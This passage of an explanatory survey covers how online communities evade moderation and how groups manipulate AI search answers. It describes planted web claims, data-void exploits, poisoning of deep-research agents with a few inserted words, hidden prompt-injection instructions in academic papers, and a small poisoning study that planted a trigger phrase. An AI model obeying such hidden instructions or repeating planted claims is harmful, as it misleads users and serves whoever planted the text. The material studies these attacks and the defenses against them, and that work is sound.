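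The restrictions may not have made anyone's condition worse. People who were already more seriously ill may have been more determined to keep posting, and therefore more likely to adopt the new tags. Stewart and colleagues found that people who stayed in the community longer were slightly more likely to use respellings, which fits this explanation. But even if nobody's posts changed, the restrictions may have gathered the most distressing ones under tags that Instagram was not monitoring.

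Chancellor's team proposed letting people search for the tags but showing them links to help organizations first. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in its search box. Both ideas remove part of the reason to invent a new tag, since the old one still works. Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later stopped using hashtags or any other textual clue. That makes their posts harder for a text classifier to detect, but also harder for strangers to find through search.

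Blocking words can also silence people who are trying to help. Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, studied 14,816 TikTok videos about eating disorders, dieting and body image, and identified ten coded hashtags. The videos they watched with the five most common codes often contained recovery advice and other positive messages. Another of the ten led to many videos that glorified eating disorders. TikTok had blocked searches for three of the coded tags, but also for #edrecovery, an ordinary tag for people in recovery. Some people may therefore have used the codes to avoid a mistaken rule, as health educators do when they respell words.

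Leaving content that promotes eating disorders online also carries risks. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. Twitter moderated them least and had the most content glorifying anorexia, along with close-knit groups that were cut off from other users. Discussions on the other two platforms focused more on recovery. The platforms differ in many ways besides moderation, and the study could include only what each had left online, so strict moderation would make TikTok's sample look healthier even if it didn't change anyone's behavior. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that platforms can avoid isolated, harmful groups by moderating less.

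### Closing whole communities

In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment. The most prominent were r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers and ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues tracked members of both across more than 100 million posts and comments, and compared them with similar Reddit users who had not taken part in either forum.

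After Reddit closed their communities, more members than expected stopped using the site. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Many moved to other forums on Reddit, but hate speech there did not change significantly, which suggests that the closures did not merely spread the behavior across the site.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured hate speech by counting words. They used software to find the 100 terms that most distinguished each closed forum from the rest of Reddit, then selected by hand those used mainly for hate speech, which left 18 words for one forum and 23 for the other. A former member who expressed the same hatred in new words would have appeared to improve. Similarly, if researchers had counted only the original hashtags on Instagram, the switch to respellings would have looked like progress.

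This problem probably does not explain the whole drop. The members had no special need to disguise individual words, since Reddit had closed their forums, not banned particular words. But some of the distinctive words may have been habits of the group, which would fade once the group had nowhere to meet, even if its members' opinions stayed the same. In *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues treat such vocabulary as a sign of community membership, not a measure of harmful speech, and describe the evidence on closing communities as incomplete and mixed.

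Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who left Reddit may also have continued elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* reports that when r/The_Donald moved to its backup site, activity fell and fewer newcomers joined, but the members who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization. Closing a community can therefore make it smaller but more toxic, and put it beyond the reach of Reddit's moderators.

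### Words, comments and forums

A community can easily replace a blocked hashtag. One person invents a new spelling, others copy it, and everyone keeps the same accounts and followers. Instagram's restrictions were also fairly mild. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) note in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* that a ban on searching for a tag leaves the posts online. By contrast, when Reddit closes a forum, its members lose their meeting place, archive and subscriber list, and they have to agree on where to go next.

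This difference probably partly explains why the two measures had such different results. But the Instagram researchers counted spellings and the Reddit researchers counted hateful words, in communities that had little in common. People with an eating disorder may depend on their community for support, which is a stronger reason to stay together than a shared dislike of strangers. The Instagram community was also a loose network of accounts connected by tags, with no single forum to close.

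Removing individual comments is an intermediate measure. Srinivasan and colleagues studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. Someone who breaks a rule in a heated moment may calm down even if the comment stays up, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. The researchers therefore also looked at what people posted after they broke a rule but before a moderator noticed.

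Researchers found that removal itself reduced rule-breaking on ChangeMyView in the short term, but found no evidence that it reduced toxic language, made people more persuasive or led them to participate more. ChangeMyView is an easy case because few of its members are likely to regard the moderators as opponents to outwit. The moderators usually explain a removal and allow an appeal, and a third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban.

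### Chat filters in Roblox

Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, filters chat before other players see it and replaces forbidden text with hash marks. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about 2 million messages from 105,214 users in four popular games during 2024 and 2025. The filter had masked part or all of about 4% of them. Many other messages containing bullying, threats, sexual remarks or attempts to get personal information from children got through.

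To learn how people respond to the filter, the researchers read 12,612 messages by 94 users it had repeatedly caught. These users often reworded a masked message right away, sometimes several times, until the meaning got through. They did not need a plan or an organizer, because they saw hash marks within seconds when an attempt failed. They could therefore learn the rule by trial and error, and anyone else in the chat could copy what worked.

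The researchers chose users whose messages the filter had masked at least seven times, so the sample excludes anyone who gave up after seeing one row of hash marks and cannot show how many people respond this way. But a small share of users accounted for most of the masked messages, which suggests a remedy that takes fewer resources than a better filter for everyone. Kaushik and Hasan recommend that Roblox reserve slower, more careful checks for users whose messages are masked often. Roblox could also judge whole conversations, since many harmful exchanges consisted of messages that looked harmless one at a time.

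Checking repeat offenders more closely would also make it riskier to test the filter by guessing. A failed attempt now takes a user a few seconds and reveals something about the rule, but with closer checks, each failure would also bring the user closer to a human review. Roblox would have to set the threshold for review high enough to spare children who just misspell words or swear occasionally.

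### Harmful videos on Douyin and Kwai

In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied two Chinese video platforms, Douyin and Kwai. They set up accounts that imitated teenagers and collected 186,727 videos over six months. They looked for content that could harm teenagers, including sexualized images of minors, dangerous stunts and self-harm.

Zhou and colleagues examined 1,755 harmful videos and found that about 11% described the harmful behavior in humorous, positive or coded language. About 23% surrounded it with distractions such as irrelevant slogans and visual effects. They report that the disguised videos were more likely to remain online through their first month, and they blame evasion for much of the platforms' failure to remove harmful content.

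The study's figures suggest that slow enforcement matters more than disguise, and that most creators of harmful videos had little need to hide. At least about two-thirds of the videos used neither kind of disguise. Of the harmful videos found on Kwai in December 2025, 95.9% were still available at least a month later. If the same proportions held for these videos, at least 94% of the undisguised ones survived, even if Kwai removed no disguised videos. Douyin removed more, but 83.3% of the harmful videos found there in December also survived.

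Government pressure had a much larger effect. In September 2025, China began a nationwide crackdown on harmful content for teenagers. The table shows the share of harmful videos the platforms recommended to two of the simulated accounts.

| Account | July 2025 | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account with no activity | 14.6% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Account with typical teenage likes and follows | 12.9% | 3.1% | 3.9% |

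Both rates fell by more than 75%. Only 38.3% of the videos that the researchers had found on Kwai in June were still available six months later. By contrast, 96.4% of the videos they found in October, after the crackdown began, lasted at least three months. Kwai seems to have removed many old videos during the crackdown and then gone back to removing very few.

There was no comparable platform outside the crackdown, so other changes could have contributed to the drop. Some creators may also have found new disguises that the researchers' classifier did not detect. But the rates were still low three months later, which at least suggests creators had not quickly recovered their audience.

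### Moderation by language models

Language models should make evasion harder because they can use context that a list of forbidden words ignores. Evidence from 2026 supports this for simple respellings, which the models tested by Fillies and colleagues mostly recognized. Replacing a word list with a language model should therefore push communities toward code words, which are harder to teach to newcomers and lose more readers.

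Recognizing harm in a video is more difficult. Zhou and colleagues tested several models on a set of videos in which half were harmful:

| Model | Harmful videos caught | Innocent videos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-VL-MAX, shown 128 examples | 76% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained for this task | 92% | 3.4% |

The trained model is much smaller than the leading general models, so training on relevant examples mattered more than size. The general models in the test are now old, and current ones would probably catch more. The results still show why a platform should not assume that a capable chatbot will moderate well when given only the rules.

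Most videos on a real platform are harmless, so even a false alarm rate of 3.4% produces many wrong flags. Suppose 300 of every 10,000 videos are harmful. The trained model would catch 276 of them but also flag 333 harmless videos, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Its false alarm rate on ordinary feeds must have been lower than in the test, because in October it flagged only 2.9% of one account's videos, harmful and harmless combined. But even at a rate of 1%, it would flag 97 harmless videos, or about one in four of the videos it flagged.

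Kaushik and Hasan had more trouble with false alarms. They used an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, to find unsafe conversations for people to review. In a test on 2,000 conversations, it caught 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of those it flagged were unsafe. For the main study, they kept only the flags the model was most confident about. Reviewers checked 440 of these, and 118 (27%) were still false alarms. Errors were most common for sexual content, where 41 of 80 flagged conversations were innocent, and rare for attempts to move a conversation to another platform, where at most 3 of 40 were.

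A researcher can read a false alarm and discard it, but a platform that acted automatically would punish someone for it. Children who misspell words or use new slang could be especially vulnerable. Fillies and colleagues suggest that models sometimes flag unusual text without decoding it. If so, a model could mistake an unfamiliar dialect or an innocent joke for a disguise. Their experiment can't measure such mistakes, because every statement in it was misinformation.

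A platform could limit the damage by letting a model hide only the clearest violations and sending doubtful cases to human reviewers, who would also need to hear appeals. They would then have to read many innocent posts, and false reports from organized groups would add to their work.

These tests also measured the models before anyone had a reason to adapt to them. The creators on Douyin and Kwai did not know about the researchers' classifier, and the Roblox players were trying to get past Roblox's filter, not gpt-oss-120b. If Douyin deployed the trained model, creators would learn which videos it removed, and its 92% detection rate would probably fall until the company retrained it on newer examples.

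## Manipulating AI-generated answers through the text that models read

Many companies, and some governments and scientists, now write text in the hope that AI models will read and repeat it, whereas people who evade moderation want software to overlook what they write.

### How an AI search tool writes an answer

An AI search tool, such as Perplexity or the search function in ChatGPT, searches the web and answers in its own words. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Software turns the user's question into search queries, and a search engine returns candidate pages. A ranking model scores the pages for relevance and credibility. A language model then writes an answer from the best passages and links to some of them. Deep-research agents, which write long reports, repeat these steps many times for a single question.

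Planted text therefore has to reach the model and then make it into the answer:

Pr[named] = Pr[retrieved] × Pr[named | retrieved].

If the search returns a seller's text 60% of the time, and the model names the product in half of those cases, the product appears in 30% of answers. Some researchers report the rate across all answers (30% here), and others report the rate only when the search returned the text (50%), which makes their results easy to misread.

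Groups can try to influence a model's answers by three routes:

- **Planted claims** are ordinary statements on pages that a search tool may retrieve, such as a forum post that praises a supplement. They can work within hours, but only while the tool keeps finding them.
- **Hidden instructions**, or prompt injection, tell the model what to do instead of giving it information. They work only if the model fails to distinguish the text it is reading from the orders it should follow.
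- **Material for training data** is text that a group publishes in the hope that AI companies will train their next models on it. It takes months to have any effect, but it could then influence answers even when the model searches for nothing, and deleting the original page would not undo it.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) relies mostly on claims that a search tool can retrieve. Some GEO is honest, such as the Missouri candidate's question-and-answer page.

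### Subjects that hardly anyone has written about

A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no reliable information, so anyone who writes about it has almost no competition. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether an obscure supplement is safe for a child, when the only pages about the supplement come from people trying to sell it. A results page full of unfamiliar sites might make the parent suspicious, but a chatbot's answer can hide how thin the evidence is.

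Guerra and colleagues found or created 56 data voids and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects. The planted page or its content appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always with a citation. The rate was 42% for pages on established sites or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to search engines, so pages on new sites that they had not submitted did much worse. Only 27% of the content the models cited or used came with a warning. Skeptical questions got slightly better results than excited or neutral ones, but the study was large enough to rule out only big effects, such as a halving of the odds.

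A warning in the source may not help either. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes posting preprints about an invented disease. The preprints listed authors from a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and the methods section stated that the entire paper was made up.

Liu and colleagues ran a larger test with ten AI search tools and three subjects: an invented technical concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a technology debate that many people had already written about. In April 2026 they published articles about all three on nine public sites that the tools often cited. Each article contained distinctive names or numbers, so the researchers could tell when an answer drew on it. They gave each tool the same five prompts every day for a week.

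| Subject | Tools that cited the articles | Share of answers citing them, after a tool's first citation | Share of all answers citing them | Share of answers with planted details, after a tool's first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | about 38% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | about 9% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | about 5% | 4% |

The paper gives the share of all answers, 17.5% (176 of 1,004), only for the three subjects together. The figures in the fourth column are calculated as if each subject received a third of the answers. They are lower than those in the third column because they include answers from tools that never cited the articles and from the days before the other tools first cited them.

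A chatbot can cite planted articles without repeating their claims. Once Perplexity started citing the articles on the invented concept, it cited them in 37% of its answers but never repeated their distinctive details. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, repeated those details in 66% of its answers.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that the tools mostly did not pick up the other subjects. That is fair for the product and the opinion, but Liu and colleagues also tested ten more invented subjects, including foods, places and entertainment, and nine of them produced at least one citation or planted detail. Typically, about half the tools cited the articles, as did 32% of all answers. The invented product may therefore have done poorly more because the questions asked for comparisons and buying advice than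 because the tools generally resist invented things. Liu and colleagues caution that their subjects differed in several ways at once, so they cannot isolate a cause.

### Where a post appears

AI search tools draw many of their citations from a few sites. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations and found that the 20 sites each tool cited most supplied between 21% and 71% of that tool's citations. Many of these sites accept posts from the public. The researchers tested 22 of them and found it fairly easy to open an account and post on 15.

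The researchers published matched articles about five little-known places on sites that AI tools cited often and sites they cited rarely. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The best result for a rarely cited site took 20 articles, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week. A newcomer could benefit from an often-cited site's reputation with AI tools by publishing there, much as spammers used magazines' reputations in Google's results.

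Repetition helped less. In another test, one article on a Chinese news portal led to 24 citations across all the tools, and 20 articles led to 128, about five times as many. The test used a different invented subject for each number of articles, so the subjects may explain some of the difference.

The researchers deleted all the articles from their main experiment after 11 days, but Doubao and several other tools were still citing some of them four days later. If a site takes down a seller's post, AI tools may therefore keep citing it until the AI companies update their copies.

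### The GEO trade in China

Chinese companies were selling GEO openly before China Central Television exposed the trade on its annual consumer-rights program in March 2026. Liu and colleagues' survey, which ended that month, found 13 providers, eight of them in the Chinese market. The cheapest Chinese plan cost $280 a year, and the highest starting price was $1,130 a month. One company claimed more than 800 clients. The prices and client count come from the sellers themselves. Not all the services involve deception. Many providers monitor what chatbots say about a brand and rewrite the brand's web pages, though a few also advertise that they spread material across other people's sites.

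To test such a service, the researchers paid a provider $14 to promote an invented scientific imaging method. Within 28 minutes, the provider had put 13 posts on five public sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the planted details. The accounts were not new and had previously posted about unrelated businesses, so a check for new accounts would have missed them.

A single purchase can't show how often such services succeed. This one was also an easy case, because nobody else had written about the invented method, whereas a restaurant or phone maker that paid the same $14 would have to compete with everything already written about its rivals. The purchase does give a rough cost for manipulating answers about an uncontested subject, and it is lower than the estimated $30.50 for getting one bad Community Note displayed.

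The method evidently still worked after the March broadcast, since Doubao cited the invented concept in the April experiment the day after the articles appeared. The broadcast may have driven away some clients or made providers more discreet, but a survey of advertisements from before the broadcast cannot measure that.

### Stealth marketing on Reddit

Reddit is a natural target because OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use its content, and chatbots cite it often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Product praise that is obviously advertising on a company's own website looks like independent evidence when an apparent customer posts it on a forum.

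In late May 2026, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a community for people who experiment with supplements and unapproved drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, which some companies sell for uses that regulators have not approved. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators blamed companies that were using the community to influence AI search engines, as well as a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written material.

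A ban on a whole subject is easy to enforce because moderators don't have to work out who is a seller, but it also silences customers who want to report side effects. If those customers stop posting while sellers continue elsewhere, AI tools could end up with less honest information about peptides than before.

Reddit has also acted against the accounts involved. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's AI tools cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. The number removed is a poor guide to the number that remain, because it includes only the votes Reddit detected.

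OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, built four Reddit communities to learn what makes chatbots cite a thread. It posted near-identical material in all of them and used bots to vote and comment. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) reports that after 60 days, the company's communities ranked sixth in citations against 126 established ones. Around June 22, Reddit banned all four for content manipulation, and OtterlyAI lost its entire investment.

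Chatbots kept citing the banned communities for weeks, though less and less often. The last citations disappeared around August 8, when ChatGPT began to cite Reddit much less. By OtterlyAI's count, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations in the United States fell from 4.01% to 0.44%. The company's figures may be unreliable, since Tousseyn gives the four communities' total citations as both 474 and 3,740. If the fall is real, OpenAI's change reduced the value of planting posts on Reddit more than the ban did. It also reduced the influence of honest posters, much as Facebook's demotion of news affected good and bad publishers alike.

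### Thirteen words in a search result

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, examined how much one comment could affect the answers to many different questions. They gave three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as antivirus software, local restaurants and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and similar sites. The same few pages often came up however a question was worded, so a group would not need to guess the user's exact words.

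The researchers simulated the attack without posting anything on the real web. For each subject and agent, they chose the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often. When that page came up again, their software altered the search engine's short summary of it by adding about 13 words in favor of an invented product or service.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the altered summary | 61% | 76% | 57% |
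| Reports that named the invented product, among those runs | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Reports that named it, among all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Reports that cited the altered page, among all runs | 61% | 55% | 34% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of generated reports that cited the planted text, but in the detailed results those figures are the share of reports that named the invented product when the agent had retrieved the text. Someone who asked one of the agents a question would have seen the product 22% to 37% of the time.

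The test also assumes that the search engine would include the planted words in its summary of the page, which a group cannot guarantee. The researchers avoided this assumption in another test, where the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. They altered the three most frequently retrieved pages for each subject. The planted text made up no more than 4% of what the agents read, yet the product still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. (The abstract gives 30% to 53%, which again counts only the runs that retrieved the text.)

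The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. When the agents retrieved the planted text, they recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. The attack never began for weight-loss supplements because hardly any user-written page came up repeatedly. The researchers suggest that health authorities and similar sources dominate the results for those questions.

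The agent was more vulnerable when asked about less familiar supplements. After learning that moderators of supplement forums were already seeing such attacks, Zhang and colleagues tested another 460 questions, mostly about substances with little evidence behind them. The agent retrieved the planted text for 99 questions and recommended a nonexistent compound for 46 (10% of the 460).

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might more often discount a product that only one comment mentions. The researchers could not test commercial agents without posting false claims on the real web, but they counted the sources those agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% (3 of 748) in those from OpenAI's agent. A company can therefore greatly reduce the opportunity for manipulation through its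 choice of sources, though an agent may also read pages that it doesn't cite.

### Three defenses

The simplest defense Zhang and colleagues tried was to block sites with user-written content, which completely stops attacks through those sites. An automated judge scored the resulting reports at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 4.30 before the block. The researchers believe this small drop understates the loss in quality because the score depends mostly on how well the model writes. For example, a polished report about restaurants could score well without including any diners' opinions. Groups could also move to sites the blocklist missed.

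Another defense was to look for strange text in the search results. Earlier attacks on language models often used garbled strings of words, which a filter can detect because they are hard to predict. But Zhang and colleagues' planted sentences were more predictable than the writing of real forum users, so such a filter would have discarded honest comments and kept the planted ones. A language model could instead judge whether each passage looked promotional. The researchers estimated that checking only user-written pages this way would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, but they did not measure how well it would work.

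The last defense was to check the finished report, but a successful attack usually changed only a sentence or two. The altered reports were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. It would have been fairer to measure how similar two clean reports on the same question were. In practice, a company would not have a clean report for comparison, because it would not know which pages to leave out.

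These results do not cover a defense that people use all the time, checking a second source. An agent could refuse to recommend anything that appears on only one page. A group would then have to plant its claim in several places, as the $14 provider did, which would cost more and leave more traces. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for near-identical posts on several sites at about the same time, and for accounts that suddenly change subject. They did not test these signals and warn that nobody knows how many honest posts would trigger them.

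### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published millions of articles in 2024 but attracted few human readers, so researchers suspected that the articles were meant for AI models. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, called this "LLM grooming".

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network was known to spread, and some prompts asked for the false claim directly. The result therefore reflects what can happen when someone asks about these stories and doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

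Alyukov and colleagues disputed the grooming explanation later that year in a study of four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. As Guerra and colleagues summarize the argument, such sites appear in answers because of data voids, not because someone has flooded the web with disinformation.

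The two explanations call for different remedies. If the network has influenced what models learn in training, AI companies need to filter their training data. If the problem is data voids, reliable publishers can help by covering obscure rumors they would normally ignore, and chatbots can decline to answer when the only sources are unreliable.

But the explanations can overlap. A network that publishes millions of articles in many languages will be the only source on a large number of minor stories, even if it doesn't look for data voids. Guerra and colleagues' experiment shows that one page can be enough to influence an AI answer in such cases. The volume may matter because it covers so many subjects, not because it outweighs reliable reporting on any of them.

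The evidence for an effect through training is much weaker than for one through search. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, it evidently found the article on the web. Researchers could separate the two routes by asking the same questions with search turned off, and by comparing models trained before and after the network began publishing. In principle, a small amount of text can affect training. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents could train models of various sizes to produce gibberish in response to a rare phrase. Changing how a model answers questions about a well-covered war is much harder, because the planted documents would have to compete with all the others about it.

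### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Some reviewers for journals and conferences paste the papers they receive into a chatbot and ask for a review. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were meant to make AI models give favorable reviews, and were in white or extremely small text so that human readers wouldn't see them.

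The papers seem to have been separate efforts, although each paper's coauthors shared an interest in the result. One author defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. An instruction that made the chatbot reveal itself would serve that purpose, but one that asks for praise also benefits the author if nobody notices it.

The organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field, called such instructions scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were not supposed to use chatbots. The following year the organizers hid their own instructions in the copies of papers they sent to reviewers, so that a chatbot would include particular phrases in its review. In March 2026 they announced that they had rejected 497 papers because one of each paper's authors, while serving as a reviewer, had used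 AI after agreeing not to.

ICML's test is good evidence that hidden instructions could still influence widely used chatbots in early 2026. It caught only reviewers who gave the file to a chatbot and missed the odd phrases, so it does not measure how many used AI in total. It also does not show that an instruction to praise a paper would work equally well. A reviewer is less likely to notice a couple of harmless phrases than unexplained enthusiasm for a weak paper, and a model may be more likely to produce them.

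Conferences can deal with hidden text more easily than search engines can deal with planted claims. Software can compare the text in a file with what is visible on the page, and there is no good reason to include hidden instructions to a reviewer. But a false product review looks just like an honest one.

### Google's 2026 rules

In May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam beyond attempts to raise a page's ranking to cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results, and in June it released a spam update. The rule makes clear that GEO can break Google's policies, but applying it requires telling manipulation apart from legitimate efforts to make a page clear and easy to cite. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can identify paid GEO from a single page, because the page does not show who paid for it or why.

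Google also has less control over a planted comment than over a spam site. It can remove a spam site from its results without losing much. If a seller adds a comment to a useful Reddit thread, Google has to leave out the whole thread, ignore the comment or wait for Reddit to delete it.

It is too early to credit the new rule or the June update with any reduction in manipulation. Liu and colleagues' measurements, taken shortly before both changes, provide a baseline. In April, once Google's AI search had started citing the articles about the invented concept, it did so in 45% of its answers and repeated their distinctive details in 6%. Repeating the experiment with new invented subjects could show whether Google's figures had fallen by more than those of other AI search tools.

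### What happens when everyone optimizes

Even if Google stopped every deceptive post, publishers would still have a reason to rewrite honest pages in whatever style AI models prefer. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated 20 rounds of such rewriting. They started with documents that answered 120 queries in six areas, three of which involved recommending products and three answering questions. Each round had these steps:

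1. An AI model ranked the documents for each query.
2. A simpler statistical model compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and number of citations. It picked the five that best separated the two groups and calculated the winners' average on each.
3. Another AI model rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to bring them closer to those averages, with instructions to preserve the facts.

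Every fifth round, an AI model from a third company scored each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated

ρ = rank correlation between −‖φ(d) − φ\*‖ and Q(d).

Here φ(d) is document d's values on the five chosen features, φ\* is the winners' average, and Q(d) is the document's quality score. A positive ρ means that documents closer to the winners' average tend to have higher quality scores. A ρ of zero means that closeness to that average does not help predict quality.

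| Area | ρ at the start | ρ after 20 rounds | Quality at the start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Winning features became less closely linked to quality in all six areas, but the documents did not generally get much worse. Quality rose in retail, barely changed in news and debate, and fell in the other three, most of all in books. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law. As weaker documents adopted the winners' style, it became less useful for identifying good documents, even where the documents were as good as before.

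Gao and colleagues used two controls to check whether the rewriting had to be aimed at the ranking to have this effect. When they ranked the documents repeatedly without rewriting them, the documents' similarity to one another did not change, as expected. When they rewrote documents toward randomly chosen features, ρ changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when they rewrote toward the winners. The debate control is not very informative, because ρ started at only 0.009 there and had little room to fall. The retail and news controls support the conclusion that chasing the ranking caused most of the decline, though about a third of the decline in news may have come from rewriting of any kind.

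The correlations were weak from the start and varied a lot between rounds. In news, ρ was higher after 15 rounds (0.191) than at the start, then dropped to 0.060 at the end. The finding that ρ fell in all six areas therefore depends partly on when the simulation stopped.

The simulated publishers also knew which features the winners shared, while real sellers have to guess at the ranking. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented facts in only 3.4%, but real sellers may be less honest. The ranking model also never changed during the simulation, whereas OpenAI's apparent shift away from Reddit suggests that a company can make a popular strategy nearly worthless within days.

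## Whether hiding or randomizing the rule protects it

Many platforms keep their ranking and moderation rules secret to prevent gaming. The case for secrecy depends on three claims:

1. A group needs to know a rule in order to game it.
2. Secrecy keeps the group from learning the rule.
3. Honest users lose less from secrecy than the platform gains by preventing gaming.

### How groups learn a hidden rule

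A group can game a rule without knowing much about it. The students who competed for first place in search rankings did not know the formula, so they copied whichever text had won. A group mainly needs a rough idea of which changes help, and each ranking or removal provides some evidence.

Secrecy mostly affects how many outcomes a group has to observe to work out the rule. Suppose 10% of posts in a group's usual style reach a large audience, and a new style would raise this to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, someone would need about 3,800 posts in each style. One person posting twice a day would need more than ten years, and the platform would surely change the rule before then. A group with 1,000 accounts posting at the same rate could finish in four days.

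People also pool outcomes they already have. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) mention a German project that collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. In the 2026 revision of *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk simulated people who face a hidden rule and tell one another whether it accepted them, with 5% of the reports wrong. On credit card fraud data, hiding the rule stopped helping the designer within 100 pooled reports. This was an easy case because the simulated people already had a list of possible rules. A real group starts with less information, but it can choose its own tests.

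### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues measure what secrecy does to a rule's accuracy. If f is the real rule and f̂ is what people believe it to be, then

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where err(f, f̂) is the share of people whom the rule sorts wrongly when they respond to their belief, and err(f, f) is the share when they know the rule. A positive price means that secrecy makes the rule less accurate.

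In the earlier cutoff example, people score from 0 to 100, and those at 60 or above are qualified. Passing adds 10 to a person's payoff, and each faked point subtracts 1.

| Real cutoff | Cutoff people believe in | Who passes | Scores sorted wrongly (of 101) | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 (published) | 60 and up | 0 | |
| 70 | 68 | 70 and up | 10 | +9.9 points |
| 70 | 72 | 62 and up | 2 | +2.0 points |
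| 60 | 60 (published) | 50 and up | 10 | |
| 60 | 58 | 60 and up | 0 | −9.9 points |
| 60 | 62 | 52 and up | 8 | −2.0 points |

People who think the cutoff is 68 instead of 70 are wrong about only two scores, but their mistake changes the result for everyone qualified who scores from 60 to 69. Those at 60 to 67 raise their scores only to 68, and those at 68 and 69 do nothing because they think they have already passed. Ghalme and colleagues prove that whenever secrecy changes someone's result in their model, it turns an acceptance into a rejection. This reduces accuracy if the designer has raised the cutoff to allow for gaming, because the people rejected are qualified. If the designer has left the cutoff at 60, the people rejected are unqualified, and secrecy improves accuracy. Secrecy must reduce accuracy if it changes the result for more than twice as many people as the published rule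 would sort wrongly.

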